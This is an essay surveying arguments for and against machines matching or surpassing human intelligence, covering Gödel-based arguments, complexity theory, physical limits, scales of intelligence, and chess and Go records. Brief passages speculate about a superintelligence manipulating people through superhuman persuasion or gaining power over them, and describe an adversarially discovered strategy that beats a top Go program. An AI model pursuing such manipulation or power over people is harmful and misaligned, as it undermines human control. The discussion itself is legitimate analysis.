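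A formal system is a fixed set of axioms with exact rules for deriving further statements from them. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel proved that no consistent formal system capable of a moderate amount of arithmetic can prove every truth of arithmetic.

He showed how to construct, for any such system S, a statement of arithmetic that in effect says "S has no proof of this sentence". If S proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. S can check its own proofs, so it could also prove that the sentence is false, and it would contradict itself. If S is consistent, it therefore has no proof of the sentence. Since that is what the sentence states, the sentence is true, but S can't prove it.

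The philosopher J. R. Lucas turned this into an argument against machine minds. Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, reasons roughly as follows:

1. A machine that produces truths of arithmetic works by fixed rules, so its output matches what some formal system S can prove.
2. If S is consistent, the machine can't produce S's Gödel sentence.
3. A person can see that the sentence is true.
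4. Therefore the person can do something the machine can't, and the person's mind is not that machine.

Engineers could add the machine's Gödel sentence to it as a new axiom. But that would make it a different machine with a different Gödel sentence, and Lucas could apply the same argument to it.

The weak point is the claim that a person can see that the sentence is true. Gödel's reasoning shows only that it is true *if* S is consistent, and S can prove that too. To drop the "if", the person has to know that S is consistent. That may be reasonable for a simple system whose axioms we understand well. But here S describes the person's own reasoning, so the person has to know that their own reasoning never leads to a contradiction. By Gödel's second theorem, a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they can't prove theirs either. Assuming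 that they can therefore presupposes that they aren't machines, which is what Lucas set out to prove. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem*, Hilary Putnam made this objection to Lucas in conversation before Lucas's paper appeared.

Lucas granted that people contradict themselves, but said that they treat contradictions as mistakes and drop them. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so an inconsistent machine could prove every statement, whereas people don't believe every statement. In a 1996 talk quoted in Anand's *The Mechanist's Challenge*, Lucas said that anyone who proposes a machine as a model of the mind must vouch for its consistency. But an opponent can think a model is probably consistent without being certain, and that isn't enough for Lucas's argument. Mathematicians can also all miss a mistake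 for years. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and it took eleven years for anyone to show that it was faulty.

Penrose's 1994 version is more ingenious. Suppose a formal system F captures all my mathematical reasoning. I know that my reasoning is sound (it proves only truths), so F is sound too. So is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F. I can therefore see that the Gödel sentence of F′ is true. F′ can't prove that sentence, yet by assumption it can prove whatever I can, so I can't be F. The argument still requires me to know that my own reasoning is sound, which Chalmers considers its greatest vulnerability. Penrose replies that only "unassailable" conclusions count, not slips that mathematicians later correct. But mathematicians can mistake a flawed proof for an unassailable one, as Kempe's readers presumably did.

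Paul Benacerraf, another philosopher, pointed out that even a consistent person might be a machine so complicated that nobody could work out its rules, let alone write down its Gödel sentence. Gödel himself concluded in 1951 only that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine or some problems about whole numbers are absolutely unsolvable. Lucas believed that Gödel favoured the first option, but the theorem is compatible with both. Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, likewise finds that the theorem doesn't by itself imply that minds aren't mechanical. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) disputes the machine's supposed limitation, arguing that standard arithmetic can verify that its actual derivations contain no contradiction, even though it can't prove the particular formula Gödel used to express consistency.

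If the argument worked, no ordinary computer could reproduce everything a human mind does, but the practical consequences might be small. Lucas claimed only that the mind beats any given machine in one respect, so a machine could fail on its own Gödel sentence and still outperform people at everything else. The argument also covers only machines that never contradict themselves, and today's language models often do. *Incompleteness for stably computable formal systems* (2022) cites Turing's suggestion that the obvious way around Gödel is to give up on consistency, which would mean allowing the machine to make mistakes, as people do.

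### Why a worst-case limit can matter so little

In 1936 Church and Turing proved a related limit. No procedure can take any statement in first-order logic, a standard formal language, and always finish with a correct answer about whether the statement has a proof. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked for such a procedure.

Machines can prove hard theorems even though Church and Turing's theorem is true. As Klainerman explains, a program can check every possible proof in a formal system one by one, and it will eventually find a proof if one exists. If there isn't one, it may search forever. A blind search is usually far too slow, but AI can suggest promising approaches and useful intermediate steps. By the autumn of 2026, AI systems had proved results that generations of mathematicians had tried and failed to prove.

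Their theorem is a worst-case limit, so it rules out a method that succeeds on every possible case but doesn't establish how well a method can do on the cases people care about. Human mathematicians don't have a procedure that settles every question either, yet they can still do mathematics.

The same distinction applies to speed. The P versus NP problem asks, roughly, whether every problem whose solution is quick to check is also quick to solve. Most computer scientists expect the answer to be no. But *Respect the P v NP Problem* (2026), a post on the theory-of-computing blog Computational Complexity, observes that AI and other advances already bring most of the benefits a "yes" would bring.

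Worst-case limits matter when the cases that come up are hard. Cryptographers choose such cases on purpose. If someone encrypts a message with a secret random key and uses the key only once, no learner, however clever, can predict the result. An impossibility proof about intelligence therefore has to show that human thinking is also one of the hard cases.

### Is learning to be human-like intractable?

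In the best-known recent attempt, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues accept that thinking is a form of computation, which Lucas and Penrose deny. But they claim to prove that creating human-like AI by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the time or data required grows so fast with the size of the problem that it soon exceeds any realistic supply.

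They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many examples as she likes from a distribution D of human behaviour. Each example pairs a situation *s*, written as a string of *n* ones and zeros, with something a person might do in that situation. *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *Bₛ* contains those that people might show in situation *s*. The engineer has to find a program, no longer than some limit *K*, that picks a human-like behaviour slightly more often than random guessing would:

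Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

Here *A(s)* is what the program does in situation *s*. If people might respond in 10 of 1,000 possible ways, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program has to beat 1% by the margin ε(n). The margin may shrink as situations get longer, but no faster than one divided by some fixed power of *n*. The engineer doesn't have to succeed every time, and her chance of finding such a program may also shrink with *n*, subject to the same limit. She also gets perfect data, any existing or future learning method, and a guarantee that a suitable program exists.

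The proof relies on an earlier result by the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara about two kinds of data source. In the first, a short and efficient program predicts every answer perfectly. In the second, no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Hirahara showed that, under standard assumptions, no efficient method can always tell which kind it has. If Dr. Ingenia had an efficient learning method, she could run it on the data and test the resulting program on fresh examples. If the program beat chance, she would know the source was the first kind. Since no efficient method can always tell the two apart, van Rooij and colleagues conclude that she can't have such a learning method. They call the result the Ingenia Theorem and infer that any AI built in the next few decades will be at best a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. They reply to people impressed by current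 systems that anyone who finds an AI very human-like hasn't tested it critically enough.

In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (2024), the computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy identifies what looks like a fatal gap in the argument. The symbol D stands for human behaviour in the story about Dr. Ingenia, but in the proof it stands for any data source that an efficient program can generate, including Hirahara's artificial ones. A method could learn human behaviour and still fail on the artificial sources. The proof therefore shows only that no efficient method can learn every learnable-looking pattern, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

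He tests the proof by replacing human behaviour with something else. The same steps would "prove" that no machine can feasibly learn to classify the photographs in ImageNet, a large labelled collection, but a neural network did so in 2012. They would even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell dark pictures from light ones.

Human behaviour has a lot of structure. For instance, a person's chess moves obey the rules of chess. Learning methods also inherently favour some patterns over others, and a method that favours the kinds of patterns found in the data can succeed where a blind search would fail. To repair the proof, somebody would have to define human-like behaviour mathematically and then show that it contains patterns that are hard to learn. One possible argument is that people can carry out almost any algorithm, including ones whose results are very hard to predict. But people usually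 need pen and paper for that, and learning is easier when the learner has access to the intermediate steps. Guerzhoy claims only that nobody has proved that machines can't learn human behaviour.

Language models also provide some direct evidence. They predict a human behaviour, the choice of the next word, far better than chance, even after passages thousands of words long. No single system can refute the theorem, because it concerns how the difficulty grows, but this success would be surprising if human behaviour were one of the hard cases.

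Van Rooij and colleagues say that their proof holds even if all human thinking is efficient, because it concerns how hard the program is to find, not how hard it is to run. Read literally, though, it would also make it impossible for children to learn to behave like the people around them, which they do from a few years of examples. Evolution gives children a head start, but the theorem allows Dr. Ingenia any head start she likes. Children can succeed because they have to learn only human behaviour, not every conceivable pattern, and the same is true of a machine.

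The child's head start also needs an explanation. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, argues that if no physical process can feasibly produce creatures with human-level language, then either P equals NP or our existence is an exponentially unlikely accident. A defender of the theorem could answer that evolution had an easier task, because it didn't have to match an existing human and could produce whatever worked. That seems a fair distinction, but engineers can also build whatever works. A program can design good bridges without making the choices a person would make, so even a repaired theorem would limit the imitation of people and leave open other ways to build competent machines.

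### Is the brain too complex to model?

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith draw their barrier from the theory of complex systems. Landgrebe and Smith, in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics. Their argument is that:

1. The only way to build human-level AI is to emulate the human brain and nervous system in software.
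2. An emulation requires a mathematical model that predicts how the system will behave.
3. Nobody can build such a model of a complex system, and the brain is one.
4. Therefore human-level AI is impossible.

In their sense, a complex system's behaviour depends on more than its last step or two, and averaging over time and space loses information about it. Turbulence is one of the simplest examples. They compare human-level AI to a perpetual motion machine and say they mean it will "not ever" happen.

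The computer scientist William Rapaport thinks Landgrebe and Smith have shown only that nobody knows how to build human-level AI yet. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023), he notes that they repeatedly speak of "existing" or "known" mathematics and then conclude that no mathematics could ever work. To support this step, they cite physicists such as Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary advance would never come, but an expert's pessimism isn't a proof. As an example of the kind of impossibility they mean, Landgrebe and Smith mention Turing's result that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Turing proved this by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction, and they offer no comparable proof. The comparison with perpetual motion also fails, because perpetual motion conflicts with known physical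 laws and human-level AI doesn't.

Even if they are right that no model can predict a brain exactly, it doesn't follow that engineers need one that can. The aim would be a system that behaves within the normal range for people, as a simulated storm does for storms, not a forecast of one particular individual. People also act on rough, incomplete pictures of the world, as when they drive without predicting traffic exactly. Rapaport adds that the book's own examples of complex systems include steam engines and computers, which people build anyway.

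The premise that emulation is the only way looks even weaker now that language models do so much without it. The book argues that machines won't master language, and Rapaport quotes its claim that nobody could even begin to collect the data needed to train a network to respond appropriately throughout any given conversation. *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will "never" rule the world* (University at Buffalo, 2022) announced the book in August 2022, about three months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Networks trained on text now hold long conversations on almost any subject. They still make mistakes, as people do, but they should not be able to converse this well if mastering language were mathematically impossible for machines.

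In the announcement, Smith says that machine learning can beat people in "completely rule-determined confined settings" but can't discover the rules of activities in an open environment. Tests can settle that claim, since it is about performance. In a later essay, *Reality cannot be turned into mathematics*, the two hold that no model can fully capture a brain or the climate. They may well be right, but a useful machine doesn't need a full model of either.

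### Dreyfus and the limits of written rules

Dreyfus was reacting to an earlier generation of AI and to its builders' confidence. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, declared that there were already machines "that think, that learn and create". He expected them to handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind within a "visible future". These machines ran symbolic programs, in which programmers wrote out facts and logical rules and the computer drew conclusions from them.

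In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that this approach was bound to fail because human thinking mostly doesn't follow a logical pattern. As Landgrebe and Smith summarise him, only a tiny fraction of our mental activity produces the logical form we give our thoughts. An experienced driver, for instance, slows down because the car ahead is moving oddly, but may not be able to say what was odd. A programmer can't write down a rule that the driver can't state.

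Dreyfus was right about the AI of his time. Symbolic programs did well in small artificial worlds with a fixed list of objects and actions, but they failed on tasks that required everyday knowledge, because there was always another exception that nobody had written down. In the 1992 edition of his book, Dreyfus still maintained that he had been right from the beginning, and after twenty years he had little reason to change his mind about symbolic AI.

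Engineers got past the problem by training networks instead of writing the missing rules. Nobody can give a complete set of rules for recognising a dog in a photograph, and the network that learned ImageNet didn't need one. A computer running it still follows rules, but they are rules for multiplying and adding numbers, not for recognising dogs. So Dreyfus's observation that people can't write their skills down as rules has held up well, even though the conclusion that computers therefore can't have those skills was wrong. The success of neural networks also counts against him less than it may seem, because he hadn't ruled them out and his argument was strongest against programming with hand-written rules.

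### Where the ceiling would be

None of these arguments would put a ceiling exactly at the human level. Landgrebe and Smith put it much lower, saying that machines can't reach the general intelligence of a crow. The Ingenia Theorem would also keep machines far below us, at barely better than chance, but only at imitating people. Dreyfus's limit is what written rules can capture, which varies by skill. It is above the best humans in chess, which symbolic search programs mastered, and below a small child in recognising faces.

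Lucas and Penrose come closest to proving that machines cannot match people, because theirs is the only argument here based on something people can supposedly do and no computer can. Even if people did know that their own reasoning was consistent, their advantage would be in recognising a special class of mathematical truths. A machine without that ability could still be far better than any person at physics, persuasion or breaking into computers.

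## How much room there is above the human level

None of those arguments puts the limit of intelligence at the human level, but the limit could still be only slightly higher. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, observes that science knows of no physical quantity that is infinite, so intelligence presumably has a limit too, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" People who expect machines to exceed us as far as we exceed insects believe the limit is far above us. To defend that belief, they need to give a reason to expect a large gap and explain what it would consist of.

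### What a machine can have that a brain can't

The human brain evolved under several limits that don't apply to computers. AISafety.info, an introductory website about AI risk, points out that a baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, whereas a computer can fill a warehouse. An adult brain takes up about 1.3 litres and runs on about 20 watts. Companies are now building data centres that draw a gigawatt, as much power as 50 million brains.

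Chips use power less efficiently than the brain does. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, a forum post, puts the brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which is also Carlsmith's best guess. NVIDIA's H100 chip does about as much arithmetic but draws 700 watts, 35 times as much as a brain. A gigawatt would still run about 1.4 million H100s.

Brain cells are also slow. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times a second, while a chip's clock ticks more than a billion times. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about 120 metres per second, while light travels at 300 million metres per second. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of a chapter in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), gives his figures for the computer's advantage: its parts are ten million times faster, and the signals between them travel about two million times faster.

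A single thought takes many clock cycles, so these ratios don't mean that machines think millions of times faster than people. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires about 200 large matrix multiplications in sequence. On the chips described in the forum post, each multiplication took about 100 microseconds to run efficiently, which allows about 50 tokens per second. A commenter on the post compared this with a person typing one word per second, which makes the model about 20 times faster.

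Another participant proposed giving every connection in a network its own circuit. The participant estimated that a network with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon as one H100 and could run about a million times faster than a brain. A critic replied that a single chip with 10¹⁵ such circuits would cover about two square kilometres. Light can cross a kilometre only 300,000 times a second, so the chip's clock would have to slow down. The proposer answered that the circuits could be spread over thousands of smaller chips. A millionfold speed-up doesn't seem to break any physical law, but it would be extremely expensive and nobody has built anything like it.

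Copying may matter more than speed. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, points out that engineers can copy an AI system along with everything it has learned, pause it, restore it from a backup, and pool what many copies learn. Bostrom (2009) noted that a new copy of a machine could start with all its predecessor's knowledge. A human expert, by contrast, takes decades to train, and much of the expertise dies with the person. People have to pass on what they know by talking and writing, which is slow. *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2024) estimates that a person's information throughput is about 10 bits per second, although the senses take in about a billion.

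Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a rough research note, estimates how much further machines could go. It measures progress in effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it:

- Better chips could add about six factors of ten. Today's chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule, and Landauer's principle allows roughly 3 × 10¹⁹.
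- More chips could add about five, if AI's share of the world's electricity grew a hundredfold and solar power on Earth increased the supply 3,000-fold.
- Better software could add about twelve. The note assumes a future model that needs 10²⁹ FLOP to train, 100,000 times as much as a person's lifetime of learning. It then adds four to ten factors of ten, because better teaching material and better algorithms could also improve on the brain.

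The software figure is the least certain because it depends on guesses about how far the brain is from the best possible learner. Together, the three figures come to 23 factors of ten. That leaves enormous room for more computation, but intelligence may not grow in proportion. Genewein and colleagues consider it possible that each tenfold increase in effective compute adds only the same fixed gain in ability, in which case 23 factors of ten would produce 23 such gains.

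### Speed, numbers and quality

Bostrom distinguishes three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, as a company or a scientific field does. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice.

The physical facts directly support speed and collective superintelligence. If a machine as able as a good engineer ran a million times faster than a person, it would do forty years of work in 21 minutes. If its owners had a million times the hardware that one copy needs, they could instead run a million copies.

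More minds don't always help, though. *Superintelligence 5* notes that someone who works ten times faster will find a fact on the internet ten times sooner, but ten people searching at once will find it only a little sooner than one. One commenter on that summary used four lists of significant advances to estimate that advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. The count is unpublished, and others in the discussion disagreed about the cause. Perhaps scientists can't keep up with one another's work, or perhaps earlier scientists made the easy discoveries. Copies that share memories might avoid the first problem but would still face the second.

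The case for quality superintelligence is less direct. Bostrom draws an analogy with the difference between people and other animals, or between people who have a particular mental ability and people who lack it. More room, power and speed give engineers more to work with, but engineers would still have to work out how to build a better kind of mind. Bostrom acknowledged in 2009 that such advantages are harder to predict, though he thought they might matter more than speed and memory. He also argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others, because a fast enough mind could spend what felt like centuries designing a better one.

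The insect comparison is about quality of thought. A honeybee that thought a million times faster still couldn't do algebra, for the same reason that Vinge doubted a sped-up dog would reach any human insight. So the physical evidence is strongest for the forms of superintelligence whose advantage over us would least resemble our advantage over insects.

### What a honeybee's brain can tell us

A honeybee has about a million neurons and a human has about 86 billion, so the ratio is

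86,000,000,000 / 1,000,000 = 86,000

If the human brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, a machine that exceeded it by the same ratio would perform 8.6 × 10¹⁹. About 21,500 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips could do that much computation, and they would fit in one large data centre. The memory is much harder to provide. If one brain needs the fast memory of 350 to 3,500 chips, the machine would need that of 30 million to 300 million chips, unless its designers found a way to use slower and cheaper storage.

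Companies already run data centres that can do that much arithmetic, but none exceeds a person's intelligence by as much as a person's exceeds a bee's. Perhaps they lack the memory or the right software. Either way, intelligence clearly doesn't increase 86,000-fold when the hardware does.

Neuron counts are a poor measure of intelligence even among animals. An African elephant has about 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, though nearly all are in the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps control movement. Counting only neurons in the neocortex, the outer layer most closely associated with human thought, doesn't solve the problem, because long-finned pilot whales have more than twice as many there as people do. People have been to the Moon with only three times as many neurons as a chimpanzee, which has about 28 billion.

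People who lived 50,000 years ago had about as many neurons as people today, but no writing, mathematics or engines. Much of what separates us from insects is knowledge built up over thousands of generations. The wiring matters too, as Shiu and colleagues found when they shuffled the connection strengths in their model of a fly's brain.

Honeybees can also learn an abstract rule with only a million neurons. Researchers have trained them to tell "same" from "different" and to apply the rule to patterns they had never seen. The gap in intelligence between insects and people is therefore not simply a matter of brain size.

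### Whether intelligence has a single scale

Kelly thinks nobody can measure how much room there is above the human level. If intelligence were a single quantity, we should be able to rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse, a squirrel and an octopus by intelligence, but no scientist can. A squirrel remembers for years where it put several thousand acorns, which no person can do.

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) give a philosophical argument that any overall score for intelligence depends on the choices of whoever designs it. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in an environment, and there is no neutral way to weight the huge number of possible goals and environments. They expect AI to remain a "strange intelligence", superhuman at some tasks and worse than people at others, with errors that hardly any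 person would make, such as taking a strawberry for a toy poodle. They don't conclude that such a system is stupid, because people have blind spots too, as optical illusions show.

The 2016 *Superintelligence FAQ*, a popular introduction, uses two imaginary scales to show how much the choice of scale matters. The first gives a chimpanzee 30, an average person 100 and Einstein 200. The second follows evolutionary history more closely and gives the chimpanzee 60, the average person 98 and Einstein 100. The gap between the average person and Einstein is half of Einstein's score on the first scale and a fiftieth on the second.

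People who agree on which of two systems is better can still disagree about how much better it is. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) uses reliability as an example. If one system fails once in 100 tasks and another once in 10,000, it is correct to say either that the second succeeds about one percentage point more often or that it goes 100 times longer between failures. Ord makes the same point about chess, where progress that looks steady in rating points looks exponential in the odds of winning.

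The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who are also among the authors of *From AGI to ASI*, did propose a universal scale in 2007. It scores an agent π on every task μ that a computer could in principle simulate:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

V is how well the agent does on the task, from 0 to 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the task. Simpler tasks count for more, and ten extra bits cut a task's weight to about a thousandth. This makes Kelly's question about the maximum precise, because mathematicians can define the agent with the highest possible score. But neither the agent nor the score is computable, so nobody can use the formula to find out how far below the maximum people are. The weights also depend on the programming language used to describe the tasks, so the formula is not the only reasonable scale for intelligence.

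A machine could be far above us even if there is no single scale of intelligence. Bees are better than people at some things, such as seeing ultraviolet light and steering by the polarisation of the sky. We still consider people far above bees because people do better at an enormous range of things, including most of those that determine which species can reshape the other's surroundings. A machine could be above us in the same way, despite having odd weaknesses.

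Chilson and Schwitzgebel think people will probably keep some advantages for as long as machines work differently from brains. That may be true, but how much those advantages matter would depend on what they are. Kelly adds that no single machine beats an average person at every physical task, although machines as a class do, and he expects the same of thinking. But a factory doesn't need one machine that does everything, and specialised programs could also work together.

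The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2017 that intelligence is always tied to a body and a situation, so a human brain in an octopus's body might not survive for long on the sea floor. People need equipment to survive there, but they can build submarines, whereas octopuses build nothing that lets them live on land. In 2019 Chollet proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. By that standard, a machine with far more knowledge than any person could still be less intelligent than a child if it needed vastly more examples to learn the same thing.

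Human intelligence is also collective, as Rodriguez Louro and Rodger (2026) emphasise in *Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point*. No scientist works alone, and language is the work of many generations, so they consider it a category error to compare an AI system with one person. This is a good objection to the claim that a machine has overtaken humanity because it passed an exam, but it doesn't affect Genewein and colleagues' definition, which compares machines with large groups of people. Rodriguez Louro and Rodger's claim that AI systems work in isolation is out of date. Genewein and colleagues cite a system in which many AI agents propose and compare ideas for new uses of existing drugs.

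### Whether people are already universal

The physicist David Deutsch, a pioneer of quantum computing, makes nearly the opposite objection in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), where he argues that "there can be no such thing as a superhuman mind". He thinks people are universal in explanation, much as general-purpose computers are universal in computation. Unlike insects, whose repertoire of behaviour is fixed, people can create new explanations, and he believes they can eventually understand anything that anyone can. In his view there is no further step beyond a universal mind, so no mind could exceed ours in the way that ours exceeds an insect's.

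Kelly and Deutsch can't both be right. Kelly thinks the human mind is a specialised product of evolution and unusual among possible minds, while Deutsch thinks it has no limits in principle. Kelly also points out what seems to be the main problem with Deutsch's argument, which is that all general-purpose computers are equivalent only if time and memory are unlimited, and in practice they never are.

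A mind that ran a million times faster than ours might be our equal in Deutsch's sense, but it could finish a career's worth of thought in less than an hour, which would give it an advantage over us in a negotiation or a war. Our lifespan also limits what we can understand. At 10 bits per second, sixteen hours a day for eighty years, a person processes about two gigabytes. If some explanations are too long to fit into that, no individual will ever grasp them, even if nothing about them is mysterious.

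Deutsch replies that people can extend themselves with paper and computers. Paper does let us carry out calculations that we couldn't do in our heads, but a person can carry out every step of a procedure without understanding what it is about, like the man in Searle's Chinese room. Understanding something may require keeping many parts of it in mind at once, and a larger notebook doesn't help with that.

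The host of the Dwarkesh Podcast raised two more objections with Deutsch. He doubted that people can easily expand their brains' memory and speed, and he questioned whether everyone can explain what the smartest people can. He said that more than a fifth of American adults are in the lowest literacy group, which includes people who can't add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could have invented the theory of quantum computing. Deutsch tends to attribute such differences to knowledge and interests rather than to the brain itself. If he is wrong, universal minds already differ greatly in what they can do, and there is no obvious reason to think the best human mind is the best possible one.

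He may still be right that people could follow any discovery a superintelligence made, if it explained the discovery patiently enough. If so, the insect comparison exaggerates the difference, because an ant can't follow any explanation.

### Where extra intelligence stops helping

Some tasks leave very little room above the human level. In noughts and crosses, a player who makes no mistakes never loses, and a child can learn to play that way. The most intelligent being possible could do no better than draw against that child. Chess also has a ceiling, perfect play, but it is well above the best humans. Even an ideal reasoner, as Ord notes, can lose a game that is unbalanced enough, for instance if it starts with only a king and a few pawns against a grandmaster's full set of pieces.

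Weather forecasting has a different kind of limit because the atmosphere is chaotic, meaning tiny differences grow into large ones. If errors double every two days, a forecaster who measures the air 1,000 times more accurately gains only ten doublings, or twenty days. The real gain would be smaller, because the smallest errors grow faster. Meteorologists usually put the limit for predicting a particular day's weather at about two weeks, and good forecasts already reach about ten days. A superintelligence could therefore add only a few days by thinking harder.

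However, a very capable system could avoid plans that depend on unpredictable events, or prepare for all the likely outcomes, as people do when they build roofs without knowing when it will rain.

Nobody knows what the upper limit on persuasion is. *Superintelligence FAQ* cites Hitler as evidence that human persuaders can already do terrible harm, and suggests that a machine could do at least as much. It also imagines a pattern of buzzes and hums that hypnotises anyone who hears it, though it admits that this sounds silly. But people can stop listening, ask a friend or simply refuse, and some will do so however good the argument is. The limit can't be proved as it can for noughts and crosses, so researchers would have to run experiments comparing machines with the most persuasive people.

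*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) uses a simulation to explore task ceilings. An agent with nine times the intelligence setting of another finished a trivial task about twice as fast, but was almost nine times as fast at the task that left the most room for its advantage. Strong safeguards reduced its advantage in a digital task from 8.6-fold to 2.8-fold. Raising its setting further, from 0.9 to 1.0, made it at most 12% faster. The simulation's equations cap these gains, so the results can't be used to estimate how large a real machine's advantage would be. They do illustrate how much the benefit of greater intelligence can depend on the task.

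Missing information can hold back even a perfect reasoner. Kelly calls the belief that only a lack of intelligence delays progress "thinkism." Physicists 1,000 times smarter than today's would still need a particle collider to learn anything new about particles, and thinking about a living cell cannot make it age faster. For a mind that ran a million times faster than ours, a one-week experiment would seem to last about 19,000 years. In discussing forecasts of sudden technological leaps, Epoch AI also asks whether a shortage of very capable workers is what holds technology back.

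Kelly is right that experiments take time, but he may underestimate how much better a more intelligent experimenter could use them. Such an experimenter could choose more informative experiments, run many at once, and notice what people have missed in existing data. How much this would help probably varies by field, since mathematics needs almost no experiments and research on ageing needs a great many.

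Genewein and colleagues list these limits along with others that physics and logic impose, such as the speed of light and Gödel's theorem. They conclude that a superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful. They also warn that the list doesn't settle specific questions, such as whether a superintelligence could cure ageing. Ord adds that progress might stop well short of the limits of intelligence, for example because a particular kind of chip or neural network can't be improved any further.

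### What "as far above us as we are above insects" can mean

The comparison has several possible meanings, and some are much easier to test than others.

| Meaning | Does it make sense? | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Equally far up a scale of intelligence | Only on a chosen scale, and the answer changes with the choice | None that everyone would accept |
| Larger by the same ratio | Yes, but size isn't intelligence | Count the arithmetic and memory |
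| Much faster | Yes, for one task at a time | Time people and machines at equal quality |
| Better than large groups of experts at almost everything | Yes | Set both the same hard problems |
| Has ideas we can't grasp | Yes, though Deutsch denies it is possible | See whether experts can follow its explanations |
| Can do with us what it likes | Yes | Only parts of it, in safe conditions |

Of these, outperforming large groups of experts is the clearest target. Genewein and colleagues say a superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who worked on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. They also require it to be perhaps ten times faster, and to do this in virtually every field. A system could meet this standard without an 86,000-fold advantage over humans on any measure. Nobody will run that experiment in full, but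 researchers can compare a machine's results with what whole scientific fields have achieved.

Testing whether a machine has ideas we can't grasp is harder, because a failed explanation might only mean that the machine explains badly. The evidence would be more convincing if experts could check that a result was correct but still couldn't say why it was true after years of study and many attempts at explaining it.

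Most people who use the insect comparison seem to have power in mind. *Superintelligence FAQ* compares our position with that of lions, which are stronger and faster than people but live in zoos and reserves that people control. Our power over insects is less complete. In the twentieth century, Americans eliminated the screwworm, a fly whose maggots eat living cattle, from the United States by releasing huge numbers of sterile males, a plan no fly could have understood or resisted. But people have fought mosquitoes for far longer, with just as large an advantage in intelligence, and mosquitoes still spread malaria, which kills hundreds of thousands of people every year.

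## Where machines have passed people, and by how much

Physics leaves plenty of room above the human level, but machines could still get stuck near it because many of them learn from human examples, and a machine that only copies people may never do better than the people it copies. If this were a general limit, progress would slow as machines approached the level of the best people. Machines have now reached that level in several fields, so we can check whether progress slowed.

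### Chess and Go

Chess gives the cleanest measurements, because players have used the same kind of rating for more than fifty years. Arpad Elo, a physicist and chess master, designed the system so that the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If players A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, then A's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 0.5. Equally rated players each have an expected score of 0.5 per game, and a player rated 400 points below the opponent has an expected score of 1/11, or about 0.09.

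The best human players have ratings of about 2,850. Stockfish, a free program that runs on a laptop, has a rating of about 3,650 on computer chess lists. With a gap of 800 points, the human's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(800/400)) = 1/101 ≈ 0.01

That is one point in 101 games, for example two draws and 99 losses. The same gap separates the best human from a good club player rated 2,050. The figure is rough because the lists rate programs mostly by their games against one another, and top players now hardly ever play programs in serious matches.

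Chess programs kept improving after they reached the world champion's level. The first program to enter a human tournament, in 1967, played like an ordinary amateur. Thirty years later, Deep Blue narrowly beat Garry Kasparov, 3½ to 2½. Matches stayed close for a few years: Vladimir Kramnik, Kasparov's successor, drew with a program in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches in 2003. Kramnik then lost 4–2 in 2006, and the best programs have gained several hundred rating points since.

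Progress in Go was much faster. AlphaGo, from the AI company DeepMind, first beat a professional in October 2015 and beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. By October 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero had beaten the version that played Lee by 100 games to 0. DeepMind's own ratings put the two programs about 1,450 points apart, a gap at which the older one would win about one game in 4,000. The older program had first learned from human games, but AlphaGo Zero started from the rules and played only against itself, so at least in Go, a program can far surpass people without copying them.

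Even so, a Go program far above the champions can have a weakness that an amateur can exploit. In 2023 Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against one of the best programs. He used a strategy that researchers had found by training another program to attack it. He slowly surrounded a large group of the program's stones while playing elsewhere as a distraction, and the program didn't respond until too late. Pelrine thought a human would have spotted the danger easily. Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this mix of superhuman skill and odd failures "strange intelligence".
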